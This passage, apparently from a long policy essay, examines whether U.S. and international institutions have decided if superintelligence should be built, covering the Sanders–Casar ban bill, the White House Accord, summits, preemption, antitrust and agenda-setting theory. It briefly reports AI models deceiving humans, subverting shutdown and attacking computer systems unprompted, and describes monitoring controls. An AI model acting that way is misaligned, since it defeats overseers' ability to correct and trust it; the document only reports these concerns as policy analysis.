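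Anthropic's case therefore counts as a decision to build, and the company has given its reasons publicly. At the other companies, the founding purpose seems to have settled whether to build, and the public record shows little sign that anyone has reopened the question. Private board minutes might show otherwise.

### Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has brought the question to Congress twice in one year, in quite different forms. In March 2026 he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the Senate, which referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The bill's findings reproduce the questions from the 2023 letter, including the one about nonhuman minds, and the full demand of the 2025 statement. They also quote AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent.

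The operative sections then halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers. Work could resume once Congress had passed laws ensuring that the government reviews AI products before release, that workers share in the gains, and that new data centers neither raise electricity bills nor harm the environment. The laws would also have to let affected communities approve or reject each project. The Secretary of Energy would report every quarter on issues such as noise and cooling chemicals. The rest of the bill does not include the prohibition quoted in the findings, so a company could meanwhile train superintelligence in its existing data centers if they were large enough.

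In this case, people who were not hostile to the demand narrowed it within a single document. Sen. Bernie Sanders may have thought that a shortage of computing power would slow the companies down, as it probably would. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a release from his office, he said the issue needed "serious public debate and democratic oversight", and a moratorium might have allowed time for both. In June he turned to the question of who profits and introduced a bill on it. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, also from his office, describes a plan to give the public half the ownership of the largest AI companies. A citizen could reasonably support that plan only if she expected the companies to go on building something valuable.

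By September, Sen. Bernie Sanders was asking the first question directly. His office announced the bill as "forthcoming legislation" on 3 September in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled it on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes Sanders distinguishing an immediate pause on advanced AI from a permanent ban on superintelligence, two demands that people often treat as one. The pause would last until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. The ban has no end date or condition for lifting it, so it goes further than the 2025 statement.

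*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, would prohibit any person or entity from developing or deploying superintelligence. A new agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence that someone had built. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty the sponsors compare with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere else.

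The bill's definition is a weak point because its threshold is much lower than the usual one for superintelligence. It covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. On the day Sanders announced the ban, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. A prosecutor might argue that the ban covers models already on sale. A senator could therefore vote against the bill to keep existing products legal, and her vote would not show what she thought about superintelligence.

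Casar also wanted the ban to cover systems that are not yet superintelligent. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would forbid systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", among them the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions, or help design weapons of mass destruction. This makes the ban easier to enforce but even broader, because researchers have already found some capacity for deception in frontier models.

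Early reactions were mixed, even among people who share the sponsors' fears. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, said that the sponsors deserved credit for pushing Congress to act but that "a more measured approach is necessary". Other legislators preferred smaller measures. On the day of the first announcement, Common Dreams reported, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a Stop Rogue AI Act, under which a federal standards agency would publish voluntary guidelines for organisations that use AI agents. A year earlier, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had proposed that developers put advanced systems through a federal testing programme before deploying them. This would be a kind of licence and, depending on the tests, could prevent some systems from being deployed at all.

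Cappelletti gave the ban "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. There was no sign of a hearing by early December. It is too early to call this a nondecision, because the sponsors had unveiled the text only ten weeks earlier, still without a bill number, and most of that time fell during the midterm campaign. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reported that Sanders wanted candidates to "start talking about it now". The Democrats then won both houses. Unfinished bills lapse when the old Congress ends in January, so the sponsors will have to start again, with committee chairs from a friendlier party. For now, the question has been raised in Congress but not decided, which the original four classes do not cover, so it needs a fifth.

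The European Union's AI Act of 2024 shows that legislators were willing to ban kinds of AI they thought unacceptable. It prohibits some uses outright, such as social scoring (ranking people by their behaviour or character in ways that lead to unfair treatment). For the most capable general-purpose models, however, it regulates how safely they are built, requiring their makers to assess and reduce the risks the models create.

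### The White House

Presidents of both parties have treated building advanced AI as a national task. In January 2025, Biden (2025) promised in *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership* that "We will not let America be out-built", and in the same sentence promised to protect clean air and water. Vice President Harris, who had represented the country at the first AI safety summit, said in *Statement by Vice President Harris on the Executive Order* (2025) that her vision of AI in the public interest required the United States to remain the global leader. Both treated safety and environmental standards as ways to build AI well.

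Donald Trump was blunter. In September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence wins, using "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. Of the four classes, this is the nearest to a dismissal. He did give a reason, that China will win the race if the United States holds back, and anyone who believes this has grounds for refusing a prohibition. But he did not discuss a prohibition covering both countries, which Sanders had asked him to pursue with Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, who was about to visit Washington.

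On 29 September, six days after Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip-maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers of control that the signatories accepted. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models pursue the goals their developers intend) during training and deployment. An internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor checks them again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they identify.

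If a director on that committee learned that the controls on a powerful model had failed, the committee's job would be to get them repaired. She might well conclude that the company should not train the next model at all, and as a director she could say so, but saying so would go beyond the task the Accord gives her.

The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves, although the text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*". Amodei signed and told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety. The Accord is having some effect, since Reuters reported in early December that the signatories had agreed to set up their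 internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

The White House Accord uses "superintelligence" in the government's wide sense, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) noted in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, and its safeguards are for frontier models in general. Despite what its title might suggest, it does not settle what to do about superintelligence in the narrower sense. The administration's position on whether anyone should build it has to come from Trump's speeches, in which he briefly rejects restraint.

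### Summits, the United Nations and Manchester

Companies and presidents often answer that no country can stop alone. Governments could remove that objection at international meetings. In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and resolved to cooperate on understanding the risks. The pause letter was eight months old by then and every delegation knew of it, but the declaration addresses how to make frontier AI safe and not whether to build it.

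The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, came closer to the question of whether to build. Sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. On paper, this is a conditional commitment not to build, but the companies set their own thresholds and nobody could compel them to keep the promise. In Paris, in February 2025, the emphasis shifted to investment and access, and the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, told the delegates that the future of AI would be won by building. The hosts had already replaced "safety" in the summit's name with "action", and the February 2026 meeting in New Delhi was called the AI Impact Summit.

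None of the four meetings produced an agreement on whether to build superintelligence. Bletchley can fairly be said to have narrowed the question, because governments took up safety instead of the moratorium that was being publicly demanded at the time. By Paris and Delhi, the question hardly came up. Some governments have also formed partnerships to promote AI, and a government that wanted to discuss a prohibition would have to do so elsewhere. The Japanese Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* begins with the minerals, energy and computing power that AI requires, and calls for an approach that "promotes entrepreneurship and innovation".

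In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies that could discuss whether to build advanced AI: a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's reports, like those of the UN's climate panel, must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so its members can estimate how likely a loss of control is but may not recommend a ban. Governments can discuss AI at the dialogue, but it has no power to bind them. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines" that no AI may cross. These could rule out superintelligence, though most of the campaigners' examples were particular uses and behaviours.

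The week of Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 shows how a demand can narrow among people who mostly share a worry. Sanders urged Trump to seek limits on AI with Xi, including a ban on superintelligence. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, noted that technology executives were urging the UN to act that week. One result of the visit was a hotline for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomes in a footnote to his November essay. The hotline is worth having, but it is useful only if both countries keep building systems that have incidents.

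In the most recent proposal, on 30 November, British prime minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that a tipping point might be near, after which AI improves itself without human direction, according to the Prime Minister's Office announcement "We need to draw a line in the sand". Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

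Burnham's principle that humans must always keep control could apply to whether advanced AI should be built at all. If nobody can show how to control a system far more capable than humans, the principle implies that nobody may build one. The announcement does not draw that conclusion, and the compact's four subjects all concern AI that developers are building or have built. A developer confident of keeping control could sign without changing its plans. The label "narrowed" is provisional because negotiators have not yet settled a text, and a government that wanted a prohibition could try to add one. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before the dedicated AI bill that a parliamentary committee had asked for in September, so British legislators may wait some time to vote on such a bill.

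### What voters could decide in November

On 3 November 2026, voters made binding decisions about AI through local measures on data centers. Political Wire, citing CNBC's count, reported 41 such measures in ten states. Voters sided against the data centers in nearly all of them. Capital B reported that the industry's only win came in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents had campaigned on electricity bills, water and air pollution.

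The measures restricted construction but gave voters no say over what a company trains in a data center once it is built, or in one that it builds in the next county. A resident who wanted nobody to build superintelligence could vote against the project, and so could a neighbour who used a chatbot every day and disliked the noise. The vote totals don't distinguish between these motives or show how either resident would have voted on a prohibition, which might have deprived the neighbour of something he valued.

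Under the four-part classification, the voters decided on siting, but nobody asked them whether to build advanced AI. This is because a town has legal authority over the use of its land but not over the training of models. The voters could refuse a local project but had no influence on whether the country went on building AI, whereas the public at the motorway hearings could influence everything except whether the road went ahead. The results rule out one explanation for the silence elsewhere, that AI is too technical or too remote for a ballot, because voters answered a concrete question about AI once local officials or petitioners put one to them.

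### Converted, or heard and rejected

Many supporters of a prohibition believe that the question of whether to build advanced AI surfaced in 2023 and that the people in charge have mostly turned it into one about pace and safeguards. The official record fits this quite well, since governments and companies have produced commitments, accords, audits and hotlines but have so far not voted on a prohibition. In several of the cases above, however, nobody involved had raised the original question. The employees who wrote in July asked about pace from the start, and most governments that attended the summits did not want to stop anything.

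The demands have also become more direct over time, which complicates the claim that the question is steadily shrinking. The letter of 2023 asked for a six-month pause, the statement of 2025 for a conditional prohibition, and the bill of 2026 for a permanent one with prison sentences. Sanders focused on data centers in March and proposed a ban in September. Over the same period, official responses moved from promises of testing towards outside auditors and proposals for speed limits. The gap between what the most worried people ask for and what anyone in power offers has probably not narrowed since 2023, although both sides now take the risks more seriously.

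Defenders of the present course can argue instead that influential people heard the question, thought about it and said no. Their best evidence is Amodei's view of the 2023 letter. He thinks that a pause "made little sense back then", because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 the models had changed, some had attacked computer systems without being asked to, and he came out in favour of slowing down. Since he changed his recommendation when the facts changed, he was evidently weighing the question. Steinhauser's refusal to endorse the ban also supports this account, since he leads a group that campaigns on AI risk and has no obvious reason to protect the companies.

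His example and Amodei's show that people can reject a prohibition in good faith, but not quite that the people with authority over the matter have rejected this one. Amodei argues against stopping or pausing AI development, partly because of the good AI can do in medicine and science. The signatories of 2025 want to keep AI tools and forgo only superintelligence, so this reason counts against their proposal only if the benefits depend on superintelligence. They may, but showing that would take a separate argument about which cures require a system far beyond the best human scientists and which require only the kind of model that already exists. Amodei's reasons about authoritarian states and the feasibility of safe development apply directly to superintelligence.

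Amodei can decide for Anthropic, and Trump can decide for the executive branch within the law. Neither can decide for Congress, which could prohibit superintelligence over a company's objections and, with enough votes, over a president's veto. Congress has yet to take up the matter, and its inaction does not turn a company's considered refusal into a national decision. The claim that the question was heard and rejected is therefore right about Anthropic, roughly right about the White House, and unproven for Congress, which has the widest authority of the three.

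The new Congress should make it easier to tell whether partisanship explains why a committee chair would ignore the ban. In the old Congress, the chair may simply have been a Republican declining to advance a progressive senator's bill, as chairs of both parties routinely do with their opponents' bills. If Sanders and Casar reintroduce the ban in 2027 and a Democratic chair holds hearings on voluntary guidelines but not on the ban, partisanship will no longer explain the choice.

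## How a question is kept from a decision

Congress has not voted on whether anyone should build superintelligence, and this could have happened without anyone persuading a majority that building it is wise. Legislators may be short of time or afraid of a well-funded opponent, companies may fear lawsuits, and advocates may have decided to ask for something easier. Each of these also has ordinary explanations. None yet passes all four parts of the test for a nondecision on whether to build, though the advocates' choice comes closest.

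### What happens if nobody acts

In the United States, a company must convince a regulator that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, but it needs nobody's permission to train a more powerful AI model. If Congress does nothing, the training goes ahead, so delay hurts supporters of a prohibition and does very little harm to developers. In September 2026, some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to postpone a recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Congress normally takes a break before an election, so a Speaker could keep to the calendar without having any view on AI, but companies continue training models during the recess.

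People may generally do what no law forbids. Nobody designed this default for AI, and most software developers rely on it without harming anyone. It explains what follows when legislators don't act, but not why they don't. Still, it gives considerable power to whoever decides what legislators vote on.

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, showed how this power works. In their main example, a school superintendent proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending falls to the reversion point, the amount the law provides when no proposal passes. Because nobody else may propose a budget, a superintendent who wants the largest possible one can get voters to approve far more than they would like if the alternative is a school with no money.

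The same reasoning applies to a legislature. Suppose AI policies lie on a scale from 0 (no limits on development) to 10 (a prohibition on superintelligence), and each legislator prefers policies closer to their own ideal. The median legislator, whose vote decides the matter, has an ideal of 6, and the chair, who controls what reaches the floor, has an ideal of 2. With no law in place, the reversion point is 0, six steps from the median legislator's ideal, so she will accept anything else on the scale. The chair proposes 2 and it passes. The median legislator would have preferred 6, and she would even have voted for the prohibition over no limits, since 10 is only four steps from her ideal, but the chair brings neither to the floor.

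Suppose that state laws have moved the reversion point to 5. The median legislator will accept only proposals from 5 to 7. None of these is better for the chair than the existing 5, so he proposes nothing. But if a court or a federal agency removes the state laws, the reversion point returns to 0, and he can propose his 2 and it will pass.

| Reversion point | Median legislator accepts | Chair proposes | Result |
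|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 to 7 | nothing | 5 |
| 8 | 4 to 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 2 to 10 | 2 | 2 |

The table follows Romer and Rosenthal in assuming that an indifferent legislator votes yes. The last row shows that once a prohibition is in force, the chair can again get his proposal of 2 passed. The ban and the proposal are equally far from the median legislator's ideal, so she is indifferent and votes yes. Supporters of a permanent ban therefore need to care about who controls the agenda after they win.

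School budgets in Oregon provide evidence that reversion points matter. A district's fallback budget depended on what it had spent in 1916, increased by 6 percent a year, and was often zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990 the state guaranteed each district at least its previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this sharply limited officials' ability to use the fallback as a threat. The chair also uses a bad fallback as a threat, but to make legislators settle for too little rather than to make voters accept too much, as the Oregon officials had.

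Romer and Rosenthal's model covers a single vote and leaves out bargaining across issues and uncertainty about what voters want. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) finds that an agenda setter who can keep making proposals, adjusting each to the result of the last vote, gets her favourite outcome whatever the initial default, provided that policies can differ in enough ways. If so, strong state laws would protect the median legislator less than the table suggests, because a chair could attach matters such as child safety to his bills and build a different majority each time. But a law passed now becomes the default for later votes, and *Dynamics of Policymaking* (Buisseret and Bernhardt) shows that a setter may therefore hold back if the people who will later propose and veto changes are likely to agree with each other.

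Congress also has many committees, and a majority of the House can force a bill to the floor by petition, so no chair has a complete monopoly. A more basic problem is that every legislator in the model has a settled preference, while many real legislators may have none about superintelligence.

### State laws and federal preemption

Federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, comes closest to pushing the reversion point back to 0. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That November, Republican lawmakers tried again with language to block the enforcement of such laws (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

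Trump then tried other venues. On 11 December 2025 he ordered the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers what followed. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which would be a low number on the scale. In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would give way wherever it conflicted with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the FTC has authority to preempt state law. By late November 2026 none of these moves had produced a statute.

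The leading bill in Congress comes from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their June 2026 draft would have preempted state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill itself, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan called instead for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. A floor raises the reversion point only in states that have done little. Floor preemption has a better chance from January, when the Democrats take over the House.

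State laws have had less to do with whether to build superintelligence than the example implies. Colorado's 2024 act was mainly about discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. California and New York require developers of frontier models to disclose their safety practices and report incidents. These laws might rate a 1 on the scale, and with a reversion point of 1 the chair still gets his 2. Preemption would matter more for blocking stricter laws that states have not yet passed. But a state prohibition on superintelligence does not clearly fall under any of the FRONTIER Act's three areas, so the act might not preempt it.

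Supporters of preemption reasonably argue that a model trained in one state is sold in all of them, and that fifty sets of rules are hardest on small companies. Someone who wanted a strict national law could accept this argument.

Colorado comes closest to showing an anticipated reaction. The legislature rewrote its act before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement in May 2026, and EPIC said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". If legislators gave way because they expected to lose in court, the lawsuits succeeded without a ruling. But Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original in 2024, and legislators had already amended it once, so they might have weakened it anyway. In either case, they debated the change and voted on it. Supporters of preemption have so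 far pursued it through ordinary, open politics, with public lawsuits, published drafts and a recorded vote that they lost badly.

### Calling everything "Super Intelligence"

Losing the word for a question can also keep people from raising it. The White House's executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), requires agencies to say "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The order takes its definition from an existing statute, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The statute covers any machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives that people have set, which includes spam filters.

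In the government's vocabulary, "superintelligence" includes spam filters, so a proposal to ban it sounds absurd. Officials also have no approved term for AI that far exceeds the best humans. Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy", which may discourage officials from coining one. The order came six days after Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill.

A gap of six days is not evidence of a motive, however. Trump likes to rename things, as he did with the Gulf of Mexico and the Department of Defense, and the order's stated purpose is to celebrate what the technology can do. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that the order followed a White House summit with technology executives, which makes a promotional purpose even more plausible.

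The order has also had limited effects. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that it leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition. The State Department's page on its AI supply-chain initiative announces an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep the old term. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said Congress would not adopt the new term either, except for a frontier model close to or past "the high bar of super intelligence". When Sanders again called on Congress to ban superintelligence in early December, reporters understood what he meant.

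The renaming can't explain Congress's inaction, because Congress never adopted the new vocabulary. Congress has the widest authority over the question. This could change if Congress wrote a new definition into statute.

### The price of agreeing to slow down

Companies often say that they can't stop alone, but antitrust law makes it risky for them to stop together. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slowdown, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis had publicly agreed with Amodei on the day his essay appeared. The plaintiffs argue that this was an agreement among rivals to make slower progress than competition would produce, which would leave subscribers with less for their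 money. They also argue that an early sign of coordination was the July letter in which AI company employees complained about competitive pressure.

The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They object to a private agreement among the companies. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, who may fear the technology as much as Amodei does, said that AI "could kill us all" if profit-making companies controlled its safety through such agreements.

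Antitrust law might forbid an agreement between companies even if it were made for the sake of safety. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects the views of antitrust experts, one of whom cites a 1978 Supreme Court case about the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had banned competitive bidding on the ground that low bids led to dangerous buildings, and the Court rejected this defence. Most of the experts opposed a special exemption but welcomed guidance from the antitrust agencies. One who thought existing law sufficient conceded that, without an exemption, fear of legal risk could deter companies from cooperation that would be good for competition.

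Amodei had asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Senators had earlier secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but it had not become law when the suit began. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who wants strict rules for AI, said there was "no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate in this way. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). On the left, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse".

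These suspicions are reasonable, given how often industries have fixed prices and standards in the name of safety. But Trump has told the companies to police themselves, while officials in his administration reject the exemption that would let the companies agree on limits without legal risk. A joint decision not to build superintelligence would then depend on the government, which does not want to make that decision.

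This may be a nondecision. Some company leaders and many employees want a collective slowdown, company boards could agree to one, and the fear of lawsuits is a traceable obstacle. But Congress began writing antitrust law in 1890, so the rule also exists for other reasons. The charge also lacks a supporting comparison. Altman, who faces the same law as Amodei, said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies have more room to cooperate on safety than the dispute suggests. An internal memo in which lawyers told executives to drop a discussion of stopping would strengthen the case considerably. But since these leaders proposed to slow down, even a proven chilling effect would concern the pace of building more than whether to build.

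### Luddites, doomers and moats

Political insults can keep people quiet as effectively as rules. A "Luddite" is someone who opposes technology, after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, and a "doomer" is someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. Both words describe the speaker without addressing the argument. A legislator who expects colleagues to call her a doomer may talk about auditing advanced AI instead of whether to build it.

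Some testimony suggests that labels of this sort have deterred people inside the industry from speaking out. Carnegie Council's *Who Decides Who Decides What Conversations Are Allowed About Artificial Intelligence?* (2022) reports that critics risked being marginalised as "anti-innovation, anti-growth, and anti-future", and that many insiders expressed unease privately but feared being "silenced, sidelined, or fired" if they spoke publicly. Its best-known example is Timnit Gebru, who lost her job as co-leader of Google's ethical AI team shortly before a paper she had co-written on the harms of large language datasets was published. Google maintained that she had resigned.

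The insiders had a grievance and feared a specific penalty, as the schoolmen of Springdale did. But they were mostly worried about bias, environmental harm and exaggerated claims about AI, which are questions about how to build it. The article also appeared in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT made AI a national issue. By 2026 more than a thousand employees were willing to sign a public letter about losing control of AI, so if fear of being labeled had once kept such people silent, it was doing so much less.

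Calling a policy "regulatory capture", unlike calling someone a "doomer", makes a claim that people can check. The claim is that an industry has turned regulation to its own advantage, usually by imposing costs that only large companies can bear. The Trump administration made a version of this charge when it called AI companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The charge may well be right about a licensing scheme that existing companies helped to write. It fits a prohibition on superintelligence badly, because a prohibition would stop the leading companies from building the product they most want to build. Someone who dismisses a prohibition as regulatory capture without explaining how the companies would gain is using the term the same way people use "doomer".

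Supporters of a prohibition also label their opponents, for example by calling them reckless. Labelling is part of open politics unless it keeps the question off an agenda. To show that it had done so, a researcher would need legislators or their staff to say they dropped a proposal because of what people would call them.

### Money as a warning

In 2025 AI investors and executives set up Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million in promised funds. Its first named target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state law on frontier models and was running for Congress. Advertising against a candidate is a public attempt to win an election, but its effect on other legislators is harder to observe. A member of Congress who reads about Bores might quietly abandon a bill for fear of becoming a target too, even though nobody has threatened her.

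Campaign groups also tend to support candidates who already agree with them, so a legislator who takes an AI investor's money and opposes a ban may have opposed it all along. There is also money on the other side, since Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Fear of the industry has clearly not stopped legislators from writing AI bills. Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members had introduced dozens in both chambers by September. But some of those bills would help the industry grow, and members' willingness to legislate on AI does not show that they feel equally free to propose a ban.

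Retiring members of Congress no longer need campaign money. If they were much more willing to sponsor the Sanders–Casar bill than colleagues with similar views in close races, fear of campaign spending would be a good explanation. Without such evidence, a group's campaign spending counts as open politics, and any influence of campaign money where none is spent remains only a suspicion.

### Promises in place of a law

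A promise can reduce the demand for a decision. In the earlier example, the median legislator preferred a prohibition to no limits. Suppose the companies now promise safeguards that sit at 3 on the scale. These safeguards are three steps from her ideal, while the prohibition is four steps away, so she will vote against the prohibition she would have supported before. The companies have changed the result without lobbying her or blocking a vote.

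She may have good reason to be pleased. If the companies keep their word, she has something better than the chair's 2 without waiting for a bill to pass. Voluntary measures can also show which rules work before they become law. But the companies can break their promises once the pressure for legislation has passed, which would leave her with a reversion point of 0 and a chair who offers her a 2.

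The White House Accord, which creates no legal duties, is the obvious candidate for substitution. But Trump rejected calls for regulation earlier in September, before the companies signed, so the Accord cannot have turned him against a law. It may have influenced members of Congress. If a committee chair in the new Congress cites the Accord as a reason not to hold a hearing on the ban, that would be good evidence of substitution, but also evidence that the chair had considered the ban and preferred something else, a preference the chair would have to defend in public. For now, the Accord is a policy choice made openly, and critics can attack it as too weak.

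### Asking for less

The people who most want a decision on whether to build advanced AI may be helping to keep the question from coming up, by asking for smaller measures instead. Since 2023, members of the AI safety movement have argued about whether a pause on AI development is good policy but bad politics. Those who think it is bad politics fear that asking for a pause makes them look hostile to technology and drives away moderate allies, and they think tests and licences might achieve much of the same result. Opponents of new housing often work in a similar way. Most ask for an environmental review, more parking or a lower roof rather than campaign against housing as such, and the developer sometimes gives up.

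Other members of the movement reply that legislators cannot respond to a demand they never hear. If every visiting group asks for audits, a senator who privately favours a prohibition will think she is alone. Proposing a safety test in the hope that no developer can pass it also raises a problem of honesty. It invites the suspicion that the advocate wanted to avoid, and developers will be right to complain if they find out. Each side can cite American polling from 2023, in which about half of respondents supported a pause on AI research and about 70 percent wanted AI regulated.

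This mechanism has the best evidence, because the advocates have explained their reasoning. Some of them have kept their grievance from the legislators who could act on it because they expected to fail. A rough comparison is with the Future of Life Institute and the sponsors of the Sanders–Casar bill, which openly asked for a prohibition. They gained wide publicity and a bill, but no hearing by early December. Their experience shows that advocates could raise the demand without ruining themselves, but it leaves open whether the cautious ones were right to expect failure in Congress.

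It is also unclear whether anyone exercised power over these advocates. In Bachrach and Baratz's strict sense, power requires the threat of a severe sanction, and being ignored is a mild one. An advocate who expected to lose her funding or her access to congressional offices would be much more like the Springdale schoolmen. One who thought audits were the quickest route to a safer world was making a tactical choice, which she may revise if the new Congress takes the ban seriously.

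## The argument that advanced AI is inevitable

An advocate who asks for audits because she expects Congress to refuse a prohibition still believes that Congress could pass one. Many people in industry and government doubt that a prohibition would achieve anything, because they expect somebody to build superintelligence whatever Congress does. If they are right, legislators who never discuss whether to build it are not suppressing a real choice.

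Their argument runs as follows:

1. Superintelligence is feasible.
2. Several capable companies and governments want to build it.
3. No company, government or coalition can stop all of them.
4. One developer's restraint therefore changes only who builds it.
5. So whether to build superintelligence is not a real question.

People usually defend the claim that nobody can stop everyone from building advanced AI by arguing that no single company or country could. They may well be right, but they also have to show that a coalition couldn't, and a group can sometimes do what no member can do alone, such as keep a river clean.

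Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the boldest case for inevitability in *The future of AI is already written*, an essay for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the entire economy. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers may slow but which will still reach the valley floor. They are writing about AI that completely replaces human workers, but their reasoning, if sound, should also apply to superintelligence.

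### Three meanings of "inevitable"

Some people who call superintelligence inevitable mean that somebody will probably build it. Others use the word strictly, to mean that somebody will build it whatever any person, firm or government decides. Still others are mainly advising people not to bother trying to stop it.

A forecast can be nearly certain even when the outcome depends entirely on people's choices. A couple's friends may be sure that the wedding will go ahead on Saturday, even though either partner could still call it off. A forecast also needs a date. Borretti's *On Inevitability* (2026) points out that almost anything will happen over a long enough period, including human extinction, and proposes saying "5-inevitable" or "10-inevitable", where the number is in years. Without a date, people can easily go from a claim about what is likely in a million years to a conclusion about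 what companies should do now.

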